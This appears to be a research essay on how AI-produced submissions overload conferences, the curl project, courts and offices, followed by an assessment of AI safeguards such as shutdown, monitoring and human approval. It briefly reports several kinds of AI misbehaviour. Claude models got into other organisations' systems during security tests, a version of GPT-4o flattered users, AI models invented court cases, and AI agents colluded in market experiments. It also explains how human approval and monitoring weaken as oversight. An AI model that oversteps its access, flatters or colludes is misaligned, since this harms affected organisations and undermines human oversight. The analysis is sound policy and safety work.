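Many institutions rely on the effort or skill a submission requires to keep their workload down. A planning office can accept letters about a car park from anyone because writing one takes effort. A mathematics conference can let anyone submit because proving a theorem takes months. A software project can invite anyone to report security flaws because few people know how to find one. AI removes much of the work of producing these submissions, but people still have to check them.

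The trouble can start abruptly. Suppose an office can answer 100 letters a week. If the number of letters rises from 60 to 90, nobody has to wait noticeably longer. If it rises to 110, ten letters a week go unanswered, and after t weeks

backlog = (arrivals − capacity) × t

After a year, 520 letters are waiting, and a new one takes more than five weeks to reach the top of the pile. If 200 letters arrive each week, the wait after a year is a year. An office that monitors only its waiting times therefore gets little warning.

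The office could hire people, turn letters away or spend less time on each. Spending less time clears the queue but may make the answers worse, which is much harder to see from outside.

None of this would happen if AI made checking as easy as writing. In some fields it partly does. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that formal rules are enough to check a mathematical proof, while researchers have to test a predicted protein function in a living system. Even when a proof is correct, a conference still has to decide whether the theorem is interesting.

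### Twice as many papers

STOC, a leading annual conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. Its committee thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable guess for 2027, with perhaps many more if it didn't adopt new rules. It did adopt new rules, including a limit on papers per author, but STOC's public list still shows 1,665 submissions.

STOC set a submission deadline of 2 November 2026 and promised authors decisions by 1 February 2027, 13 weeks later. The workload comparison below assumes that every paper gets three reviews and that earlier committees also had 99 members.

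| | Earlier editions | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | about 800 | 1,665 |
| Reviews needed | 2,400 | 4,995 |
| Reviews per committee member | 24 | 50 |
| Reviews per member per week | 1.9 | 3.9 |

Few members will write 50 reviews themselves, because they can ask outside experts to help. But those experts come from the same research community, and many are probably busy with their own submissions. Papers also can't be queued for later, since the decisions are due on a fixed date. If reviewers spend the same total hours, each paper will get slightly less than half the attention it would have had before.

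AI is the most likely main cause of the jump. Submissions had been flat for two years, and two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew by 50% and 66% at about the same time. The cause is less clear for ICLR, a large machine learning conference, which went from 12,000 submissions to 20,000 and then to 60,000. It was already growing fast before the latest jump, so AI probably added to a strain that the subject's popularity had already created.

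AI now solves real open problems, so some of the extra submissions may be good research that would not otherwise exist. The committee worries that people can now produce such results without understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it. Researchers also go to conferences to learn from one another, and an author who can't answer basic questions can teach them little, even if the theorem is right. The committee also used to receive fewer weak papers because researchers who knew how demanding STOC was held theirs back. Newcomers may not know how high the standard is.

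STOC changed its rules before the papers arrived, which most overloaded institutions fail to do. Its committee describes the changes as experiments, and submissions still rose above their old level.

### Security reports at curl

Programmers use curl, a free program with billions of installations, to move data across the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has described how AI has affected the project. According to his *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), curl received three or four reports a week of possible security flaws in September 2025. A team of seven assessed them, taking from hours to several days on each. According to Stenberg's weekly update of 24 October 2026, the project received about ten reports a day during one stretch of that month.

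Suppose each report takes four hours of work in total, which is probably too low, since several people usually look at each one. In 2025, the reports would have taken the team about 14 hours a week. At ten a day, they would take 280 hours a week, which is the full 40-hour week of all seven people on the team.

Better AI has in one respect made vulnerability reports harder to assess. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), the slides for a talk, describes early AI-written reports that cited functions that did not exist and crashes that never happened. In February 2026, the project stopped paying people for finding flaws. Later reports were much better, but a good report takes longer to assess than an absurd one. Many described a bug accurately but were wrong about whether it endangered anybody. The team also got duplicates, because several people had run the same tools. Models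 that make similar mistakes also tend to find similar flaws, and a second report of the same flaw takes time to assess while adding little.

The flood does make users safer, though it has exhausted the people who fix the flaws. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced a release that fixed 22 real flaws at once. One was of high severity, a rating that curl had given to only two published flaws since 2021.

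Stenberg (2026) recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that curl received a single email on 5 November 2026 listing 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The email came from a free scanning service run by Anthropic, which curl had asked to join. Stenberg thought others would probably have found the same flaws anyway. Of the first 34 reports it assessed, the team rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity.

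The curl project has adapted by giving up some secrecy. Teams normally keep a reported flaw private until they have fixed it, so that attackers can't use it. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report all but the most serious flaws in public, where anyone can help to assess them. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the change as part of a "survival strategy" and says more steps may follow. AI caused most of this strain, though the project already had little spare capacity, with seven people looking after software on billions of machines.

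### Found but not fixed

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software with its AI models, shows the same imbalance on a larger scale. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports the security firm VulnCheck's analysis of Anthropic's figures for early November 2026.

| Status | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings | 37,966 |
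| Findings in the public register | 7,349 |
| – duplicates | 1,654 |
| – withdrawn | 419 |
| – not yet reported to the software's maintainers | 193 |
| – reported, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| – marked as fixed | 217 |

By this count, maintainers have fixed about 4% of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) shows that this count is too low. Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 of 5,087 reported flaws as patched, or about 12%. That figure is higher because it includes repairs by maintainers who never answered the report. VulnCheck also has a reason to be critical, because it sells data on vulnerabilities. Even by the dashboard's count, nearly nine in ten reported flaws were still unpatched.

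Most of these flaws may never hurt anyone. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported 442 officially catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, only two of which attackers were known to have exploited. The number of unrepaired flaws shows how far repairs have fallen behind discovery, but it is a poor measure of danger.

Part of the queue is at Anthropic itself. By October 2026 the company had more than 29,000 possible flaws and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). It then sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything. This let willing projects start sooner, but it also moved the checking from a large company to much smaller teams. KIberblick runs a far smaller AI search and checks each flaw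 before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. The small number of reports may have made them easier to deal with, but the checking probably helped too.

Maintainers will soon have less time, too. From January 2027, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 90 before publishing a serious flaw, and 45 days before publishing others. Anthropic explains in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so flaws no longer stay secret for long. That is a fair reason, but Anthropic admits that the change may put more pressure on maintainers, and it exempts findings that no human has reviewed.

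*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested whether AI can also write the repairs, using two leading models from the first half of 2026 and six serious and complicated flaws. The models seldom produced a complete repair that left the rest of the program unchanged. They often closed one route to the flaw and left another open, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. The six cases were chosen to be hard, so they are weak evidence about routine flaws, and newer models may do better. But at curl the repair is usually quick once the team has confirmed a flaw, so better patches would not reduce the hours that people spend deciding whether a reported flaw is real.

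### Courts, peer review and public comments

Courts have received filings that cite nonexistent cases. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief containing six cases that ChatGPT had made up. By late 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 decisions worldwide that dealt with material invented by AI. That is a small fraction of all the cases courts hear, but it includes only inventions that somebody noticed.

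A chatbot can invent a court case in seconds, while the opposing lawyer or a clerk may need 15 minutes to confirm that it doesn't exist. AI caused almost all of this problem. Courts were better prepared than most institutions, though, because lawyers already had a duty to check what they file and judges could already punish those who didn't.

In academic peer review, the people who check the work also use AI. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined about 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and classified 21% of them as written entirely by AI. Detectors make mistakes, and the company benefits from reporting a high figure. But even if a third of those classifications were wrong, more than 10,000 reviews would still have been written entirely by AI.

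Conferences have set different rules for using AI in papers and reviews. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, barred authors from using AI to generate text for its 2026 papers. For 2027 it allows this if they disclose it, and it limits the use of AI in reviewing (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, 2026). AISTATS will give authors an official AI review alongside the human ones in 2027, according to its *Call for Papers*. Authors will then at least know that this review came from a machine, which they would not know if a human reviewer secretly used a chatbot.

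Institutions could be flooded with public comments long before chatbots. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for views on its internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. This was deliberate fraud, and therefore misuse. Much of it relied on repeated or template text, which investigators could group together. Chatbots word each comment differently, so AI adds to an old problem and makes such grouping less useful.

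### Growth that may do no harm

A growing backlog is not always a sign of trouble. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as running experiments, over the past two years.

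Untested hypotheses don't leave anyone waiting the way unanswered tax appeals do. A laboratory with 50 good ideas and time to test ten may well do better work than one with only ten ideas. But it has to choose which to test, and if the extra ideas are mostly mediocre, sorting them adds work. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not look at how good the extra hypotheses were.

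The survey can't show how much of the change is due to AI, because a laboratory that loses money or staff also ends up with more ideas than it can test. Hall adds that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, but 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three-quarters.

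A company may cope better than a conference because it controls both the writers and the reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

This is the best evidence here that an organisation can absorb a sudden increase. Developers have to keep working with the code they write, so they have a reason to check it first, and an employer can tell them to slow down. Neither is true of a stranger who sends curl a report. But if the firm reversed the same share of twice as many changes, it reversed twice as many in total. A firm also reverses a change only when somebody notices that it is bad, so code that works today but that nobody on the team understands would not appear in this measure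 for a long time, if ever.

### Loss of judgment

Overload in an institution is usually easy to notice, because people complain and work piles up. But an institution whose staff have stopped judging for themselves may seem to be running well. Suppose a reviewer with three papers left and one evening to read them pastes each into a chatbot, changes a few sentences of the output and submits the reviews on time. The organisers see a complete set of reviews. If the author wrote the paper with a similar model, the chatbot may also miss the author's mistakes, because similar models often have the same blind spots.

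People in an overloaded institution can start to exercise less judgment, which reduces delays and makes the overload harder to see. A conference that handles 1,665 papers without delay may have found better ways to review, or its reviewers may have read less carefully. The number of papers and the date of the decisions would be the same in both cases.

There is little direct evidence that people submit AI-written work they don't understand. STOC's committee fears that some authors will not understand their own papers. Stenberg suspects that some people who send curl AI-written changes do not understand them, because when asked questions they reply with long AI-generated explanations. He is in a good position to judge, but this is an impression from one project. Curl now lets each contributor have only two proposed changes open at a time, whether or not they used AI, so that they finish each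 one properly.

Scientists' use of ChatGPT gives some idea of which judgments people hand over to AI. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. When exploring new directions, the scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. Once they had a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked the AI to refine or assess it.

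Scientists using ChatGPT asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the task needed more expertise, which looks like sensible use. The other two-thirds are hard to interpret, since a scientist may have checked an answer against a textbook or simply believed it. The study's three researchers all work for or with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, though this finding is not especially favourable to the product or its users.

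About half of the scientists in the Google survey said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, though most also said it had made research more ambitious or broader. Both could be true, because a biologist might read more widely with AI's help and still pick the experiment that the AI rates as most likely to succeed. If thousands of laboratories did this, science could become more cautious without any scientist deciding that it should, and the change would not show up as a queue. The survey is weak evidence that this is happening, because people are poor judges of how AI affects them.

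An institution could test its own judgment, not just its speed. For example, a journal might give reviewers a few papers with known mistakes and compare how many they catch with and without AI. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers, describes how to validate large numbers of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

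### Depending on a supplier

Organisations can also come to depend on a particular AI product. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on American companies that use Chinese AI models (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). The report's examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The companies chose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs called their use a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

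The companies are less dependent on the models' makers than they seem, because they can download the weights and run the models on their own computers. A maker can't switch off a downloaded copy or raise its price, and the copy will still work if the maker goes bankrupt. But everything built around a model ties a company to it, such as instructions that suit its quirks, versions trained on the company's own data, and tests that engineers wrote with its typical mistakes in mind.

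It is uncertain whether replacing all this would take years. The chairs were arguing for restrictions, so they had a reason to stress how hard removal would be. A company that uses a model to summarise customer reviews might replace it in an afternoon, while one that has built a product around the model might need much longer. The chairs are also partly concerned about what a foreign government might do on purpose, but the difficulty of switching would remain even if every government involved meant well. No strain has appeared yet in this case. The adaptation the chairs want, which includes keeping the models out of federal contract work, would come from outside the companies.

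An AI supplier's failure can affect its users, as in the case of Character.AI. The company let people talk with invented characters, which many treated as companions. Investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion. It faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, and it announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism. TechSpot reported that 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval.

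The company says that the service will keep running and that user data will move to the new owner, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. Adult users may notice little, but a different company is about to own the secrets they shared. Anyone attached to a character could prevent this only by giving the character up, if at all. The bankruptcy had ordinary legal and commercial causes. The court process served its purpose of keeping a working business alive, but it was less suited to protecting people whose main stake in the company was a relationship.

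Companies also retire models that are still doing well. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with little warning. So many users protested that OpenAI restored the older model for paying customers within days. Some missed the way GPT-4o wrote, and others described the change as the loss of a friend. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That figure leaves out anyone who was attached to GPT-4o but didn't pay, because only paying customers could choose it by then. Even so, 0.1% of hundreds of millions of users is hundreds of thousands of people.

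These protests show that people disliked losing the model, but not that they were unable to manage without it. A sudden ban comes closer to testing whether people can manage. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used records from the code-sharing site GitHub to compare programmers in Italy with those in other European countries, covering more than 8,000 people in total. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reports that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered.

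Some programmers may have recovered quickly because they got ChatGPT back, since the same study found that Italians turned to tools for getting around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky's later study of the ban, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used records of more than 36,000 people and found a more mixed effect. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones got less routine work done. The larger sample makes the later result more credible, and that result is evidence against a general collapse when the tool disappears. However, ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, so few programmers could have forgotten how to work without it. A company that has since replaced staff with people who have always worked with AI might take longer than two days to recover.

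## Which safeguards against goal-seeking AI still work

The power to switch a system off is one of the main safeguards against an AI that pursues goals of its own. Developers also train models to have good values, look inside them for signs of deception, test them before release and monitor what they do. Some of these safeguards also help with problems they weren't designed for, such as people forgetting how to do their jobs or offices receiving more letters than they can read.

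In the table, "works" means a safeguard reduces the harm in its current form. "If changed" means it would help if people used it to measure something else or applied it differently. These verdicts are judgments, and several rest more on argument than on experiments.

| Safeguard | Dependence | Influence by availability | Correlated advice | Institutional erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Can worsen | Works | Works | No help |
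| Tests before release | If changed | If changed | Can worsen, but helps if changed | If changed |
| Staged release | If changed | If changed | If changed | If changed |
| Monitoring | If changed | If changed | If changed | If changed |
| Incident reporting | No help | No help | Works | If changed |
| Human approval | Can worsen | No help | If changed | Can worsen |
| Answering questions only | No help | If changed | Works slightly | Works slightly |
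| Training good values | If changed | If changed | Can worsen | No help |
| Reading a model's internals | No help | If changed | No help | No help |

### Switching a system off

An off switch lets people stop an AI that is doing damage, even if the AI would rather keep running. It also works against bad advice from an AI with no goals. If a popular assistant starts giving out the wrong voting deadline, the company can withdraw that version and immediately stop the error for everyone. OpenAI similarly withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o. When it later removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether, the shutdown also worked, but so many users protested that OpenAI restored the model.

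Simple arithmetic shows how dependence weakens an off switch. Suppose a hospital suspects that its AI system is misbehaving. Let p be the probability that it is, H the harm it would then do if it kept running, and C the cost of working without it. If switching it off prevents all of the harm, the hospital should do so when

p × H > C, or p > C / H

With H = 100 and C = 2, a suspicion of just over 2% is enough to justify switching the system off. If the staff have since forgotten how to work without it and C has risen to 60, the hospital needs to be more than 60% sure. If C is above 100, switching off is never worth it, however good the evidence. The AI is equally dangerous in all three cases. Once people cannot do without a system, shutting it down suddenly can itself harm them.

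An off switch would not help the planning office with six hundred letters about a car park. If one company withdrew its chatbot, the neighbours would write their letters with another. If the office were using AI to read the letters, switching it off would make the queue longer.

### Testing before release

Developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, so that they can hold a model back or add protections. These tests don't detect harms such as a model doing all of a student's homework. But developers can use the same methods, sending thousands of test messages and scoring the replies automatically, to measure how an assistant treats its users.

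*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether 25 models support human agency, which it defines as a person's capacity to shape their future through their actions. The researchers wrote instructions for six kinds of test and had an AI produce 500 messages for each. Every answer starts with ten points and loses points for each fault. In one test, a student asks for help understanding a statistics problem without being told the answer. An assistant that gives the answer anyway loses seven points, and one that asks no guiding questions loses four.

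| Behaviour | What a good answer does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepts an unusual preference and works with it | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
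| Encourage learning | Guides the user without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to be, for example, the user's boyfriend | 33.0% |

When someone asked a model to make a decision about their life, the typical model hesitated and then recommended something anyway. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% on this behaviour, and xAI's averaged 17.8%.

The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, so the scores are weaker evidence about current assistants than the changes between versions are. Twelve older models scored under 10% for asking clarifying questions, while four of the latest scored between 62% and 81%. Over a similar period, Anthropic's scores for maintaining social boundaries fell from about 90% with its Claude 3.5 models to between 12% and 24% with Claude 4. Developers can evidently produce these behaviours and also lose them. Sturgeon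 and colleagues conclude that developers cannot count on general progress, or on current alignment and safety practice, to make assistants support human agency more.

A high-scoring answer is not always what a user needs. Someone who knows what they left out of a question may want a quick answer rather than a clarifying question. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as targets. People also disagree about what counts as support. When 468 people rated some of the answers, the average agreement between one rater and the others was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The scoring AI's ratings matched the human average more closely, at 0.58, but no one checked whether the higher-scoring answers made anyone more capable.

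Each of these tests is also a single message, whereas dependence takes months to develop. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) used six-turn conversations with simulated teenagers and adults. Across 48,540 conversations, ten leading models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the evaluations that looked for one, but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of those that looked for a harm. The paper cites good evidence that length matters from earlier research, in which 15 models did about 39% worse on a set of tasks when the instructions came over several messages instead of in one.

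Six turns are still very few, since the adviser in Oberman's example would pass any test of 15 rounds or fewer. A simulated user also cannot forget how to add fractions, so these tests can measure only what the assistant does. To measure dependence, developers would have to study people. The right question, proposed in *ComBodied Agents* (2026), is whether repeated help leaves someone more able, equally able or less able to act alone. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), studies of how people rely on AI rarely measure loss of skill or agency.

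None of the six behaviours in HumanAgencyBench concerns errors shared by many users. An assistant loses the same number of points for a wrong answer whether one person or a million would have received it. To assess correlated advice, developers have to test groups of people together, as Ezaki and colleagues did in their two-road study.

Good tests can make shared error worse if they lead everyone to the same few models. Suppose ten assistants each have a tenth of the users. A mistake that only one of them makes then misleads at most 10% of users. If regulators or cautious buyers accept only the two that did best in tests, and these share the market equally, such a mistake can mislead 50%. Those two might be wrong half as often, so fewer people would get wrong answers overall, but five times as many could get the same wrong answer at once. The lower error rate probably justifies this for advice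 on treating a burn, but it may not for filing deadlines, because an office that can handle a hundred late forms may not be able to handle a hundred thousand.

A useful test for the risk of overloading institutions would measure how much work a model's output creates for other people, for example by the share of its security reports that a project like curl would have to reject. A developer could estimate that share before release by asking a few maintainers to assess a sample.

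### Releasing a model in stages

Developers often release a new model to a small group first, so that any dangerous fault shows up while few people are using the model. This works poorly for harms that appear only when many people use the same system.

Suppose a million drivers choose between two motorways. A navigation app sends all of its users the same way each morning, and the other drivers split evenly. The northern motorway can carry 510,000 cars. If 1% of drivers use the app, that motorway gets about 505,000 cars on its busy days and never jams. If more than about 2% use it, the motorway jams on roughly half of all mornings. A company that tried the app on 1% of drivers would therefore see no problem. Similarly, a trial that adds five letters a week to an office with room for forty more will not produce a backlog.

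The company could instead release the app to everyone in one town. The strain on the town's roads, courts and council would then be visible while the rest of the country was unaffected. This would suit institutions that serve a particular place, but it would not help curl, which gets reports from all over the world.

Staged release could be most useful for studying dependence and influence. If a company chose its early users at random, it could compare their opinions, and what they can do unaided, with those of people still waiting. Researchers lack long comparisons of this kind, and the company could make one with little extra work. But it would have to hold the product back for months while its competitors sold theirs, and many people on the waiting list would use a competitor's assistant instead.

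### Monitoring and incident reports

Companies monitor AI agents to catch them doing something forbidden. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. To look for more, the company searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. Anthropic found no other case as serious.

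A search like this can succeed because a break-in leaves signs in a single transcript, but growing dependence may leave none. In Oberman's model, a message can build reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway, so even the strictest check on how far single messages change behaviour will miss it. Someone might ask a chatbot every day whether an email is all right to send, and always be told truthfully that it is. After a year she may be unable to send one without asking, although no single answer harmed her.

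Monitoring could still help if it tracked patterns rather than single acts. The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations showed that an AI can sort chats by how much of a decision the user hands over. A developer could use this to track whether the same people hand over more of their decisions each month. Only the developer can see whether a million users got the same answer, or whether hundreds are using the AI to write to the same small office.

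Following someone's habits for a year reduces their privacy, because the company has to keep records of them for that long. Employers have a less intrusive option. The checklist in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) includes a periodic review of how an organisation's staff rely on an AI system, and a manager could do this by looking at their work rather than their private chats.

Incident reporting lets authorities and other companies learn from accidents. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to report serious ones. According to the law firm BCLP, two of the deadlines are two days after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days after a serious cybersecurity breach. Both deadlines start from an event, but a profession does not lose its skills on a particular day, so nobody would know when to file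 the report. Companies can miss even clear events. Anthropic found one of its four break-ins in August 2026, although it had happened in January.

Incident reporting works much better for shared errors. When an assistant gives a million people the wrong deadline, any one of them may notice and report it, and a single correction then fixes the answer for everybody, whereas a million separate human mistakes would each need their own correction. Reporting works only if somebody knows the right answer, so it is more useful for deadlines than for forecasts.

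Institutions could also file their own reports. If a planning office had to report when incoming letters reached 90% of the number it could answer, the warning would come before a backlog formed.

### A person who approves every step

Developers often require a person to approve an AI's actions, so that it cannot carry out a harmful plan alone. Suppose an agency uses AI to draft 600 replies a day, and an official must approve each one. At two minutes per reply, this takes 20 hours a day. A single official working eight hours would have 48 seconds for each reply. Drafts now have to wait for approval, and if the official starts to approve them without reading them, the approval step no longer stops harmful replies.

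Approval also becomes a weaker safeguard as people come to trust the system. Oberman points out that an adviser has its influence through the human reviewer, and that reliance makes approval easier to get. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes the related point that having the final choice over whether to use something an AI made does not give people control over what it does. For example, a tenant can decide whether to send her landlord a letter drafted by a chatbot, but the chatbot may already have written a threat instead of an apology.

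Reviewing drafts also gives people little practice at writing them. A trainee who has approved ten thousand replies may never have had to work out what an applicant was entitled to, so requiring human approval could make people more dependent on the AI while appearing to keep them in charge. This is an inference from research on practice and on pilots, and no experiment described so far has tested it on people who approve an AI's work all day.

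Approval can protect against shared error if reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's. Their mistakes then stay largely independent of the AI's, but the agency saves little labour. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* lists measures that take less work, such as an interface that discourages hasty approval and a system that does not penalise people for rejecting its suggestions. Both are sensible, though anything that slows reviewers also lengthens the queue. The list's best idea for an overloaded office is to identify the decisions with the greatest impact and require a person to take part in them. An official with eight hours could spend 12 minutes on each of 40 such cases, but the other 560 would go unread.

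### Systems that only answer questions

A system that can only answer questions cannot carry out a plan unless people act on what it says. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, wants to go further by building "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict things without having goals. Oberman, who modelled an answer-only adviser, is affiliated with LawZero.

His adviser earns approval, however, while Scientist AI is not supposed to seek it. Training a system to predict well instead of to please would remove the pressure that produces flattery. That would be a real gain, but people would still ask the system first and could still lose skills.

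Restricting an AI to giving answers has two modest advantages that have little to do with goals. Because people take the last step themselves, they act less uniformly and still have to do some of the work. An agent could send letters to every council in the country overnight, whereas the neighbours in the car park example have to send their own. This slows a flood of letters but doesn't prevent it, because six hundred people can still copy and paste.

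### Good values and hidden motives

Developers train models to be honest and care about people so that they do not develop harmful goals. This training can reduce flattery when developers measure it, as Anthropic seems to have done with Claude Opus 4.7. But it does not automatically protect users' judgment, as the test of Anthropic's preference model showed.

Giving an AI well-meant values can also make its advice more uniform. If a company gives one assistant a considered view of how people should handle quarrels, money or work, the assistant will nudge everyone who asks in the same direction. Sharma and colleagues argue that people have to discover their values for themselves, and that an AI that substitutes its judgment for theirs risks disempowering them, however good its intentions.

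HumanAgencyBench offers some support for this worry. Anthropic's models supported agency best overall but did worst at accepting people's unusual preferences, scoring 25.1%. They tended to steer users back towards conventional benefits such as money. The preferences in the test were very odd, though, and someone who turns down a better salary because the other company's name is a palindrome might want a second opinion.

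Researchers examine the patterns of activity inside a model partly to find out whether it is hiding something. This doesn't help when a model gives a student a correct answer that leaves the student with nothing to practise, because the model is hiding nothing. An honest mistake would also show no sign of concealment, even if several models made it. Flattery is the most likely exception. If researchers could see that a model represented a claim as false while telling the user it was true, they could catch some flattery that the text alone would not reveal.

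### Would a well-aligned AI deal with these harms itself?

An alignment researcher could reply that this argument expects too little of an AI with good values. A truly well-aligned AI would care how its users were doing next year. It would notice that a student had stopped thinking and switch to hints. It would say when it was unsure, send the tenant to the free advice office, and perhaps warn the council to expect many letters. If so, the harms described here result only from imperfect alignment, and better alignment would prevent them.

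Much of this is right for flattery and teaching. Tutors that give hints avoid most of the learning loss that chatbots cause by giving answers, and a good assistant could offer hints without a researcher telling it to.

An assistant that tries to protect people's skills would still need to know who needs that protection. A request for a finished email may come from a busy novelist or from someone who can no longer write one, and the requests can look identical. An assistant with a long memory could make a better guess, but it would also have to judge which skills are worth keeping. Sharma and colleagues think that people lose nothing important when they stop navigating by the stars because they have GPS. Reasonable people will disagree about whether to keep practicing mental arithmetic or writing condolence letters, and an assistant that decided for them would be taking over another decision.

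Sturgeon and colleagues note that four of their six agency-supporting behaviours mostly fit with following instructions, while the other two, leaving important decisions to users and keeping social boundaries, require an assistant to resist them. xAI's models did well on those four and worst on the other two. A developer therefore can't get all six by making a model more obedient or more willing to refuse.

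Competition makes it harder to sell an assistant that keeps sending its user away to think, because users could switch to one that doesn't. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone, and those teams would face the same pressure to skip checks.

The reply is least convincing for institutions, because a council office can collapse under the volume of letters even if each assistant serves its own user perfectly. A chatbot loyal to a resident should help her write the best letter she can. If it declined in order to spare the council, she would lose her say while her neighbours' letters still went in.

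*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about AI agents. It cites market experiments in which agents divided up products or competed less without being told to, although each was faithfully pursuing the goal it had been given. Those agents had goals, so the parallel is only partial. But the proposed remedy applies to AI with or without goals, because it consists of rules outside the model about who may act, what others can observe and which actions are penalized.

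One could instead align the AI with society as a whole. It might then decide that the council had received enough complaints about the car park and gently discourage the next resident from writing. That would shorten the queue but give the AI a power over public complaints that no voter had agreed to.

An AI also can't correct a shared error it doesn't know it is making. It might do better at preventing crowding, for example by splitting drivers between two roads. This works when either road will do, but an assistant that varied its medical advice just for variety would have to give some patients worse advice.

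A far more capable AI could probably solve some of these problems, for instance by helping councils find a better way to hear residents. But people would then depend on AI to protect them from the effects of depending on it. Oberman raises a related difficulty with limits on influence that institutions enforce. Such a limit is reliable only if conversations with the AI can't change it, and the people who enforce it also use AI.

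### What current rules and company policies cover

The European Union's code of practice comes closest to covering these harms. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the code's safety chapter requires providers of the most capable models to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other systemic risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says these include risks to societal well-being and, for example, harm to democratic processes.

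A provider could therefore list dependence or wrong voting information as a systemic risk, but neither is among the four risks the code requires providers to always assess. The closest of the four is harmful manipulation, but an assistant can influence people by being available, without manipulating anyone.

The code also applies to each provider separately. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, companies commit to keeping the systemic risks from their own models acceptable. Suppose an office can answer 100 letters a week and would get 60 without AI, and five companies' chatbots each add ten. Each company can truthfully say that its chatbot alone would bring the total to 70, which the office can handle, but all five together bring it to 110, and a backlog grows.

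Another gap is that the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to providers of models and not to AI systems, although it calls on those providers to assess risks in context. People often come to depend on the finished product because of its memory, its reminders and its place in the software they already use at work.

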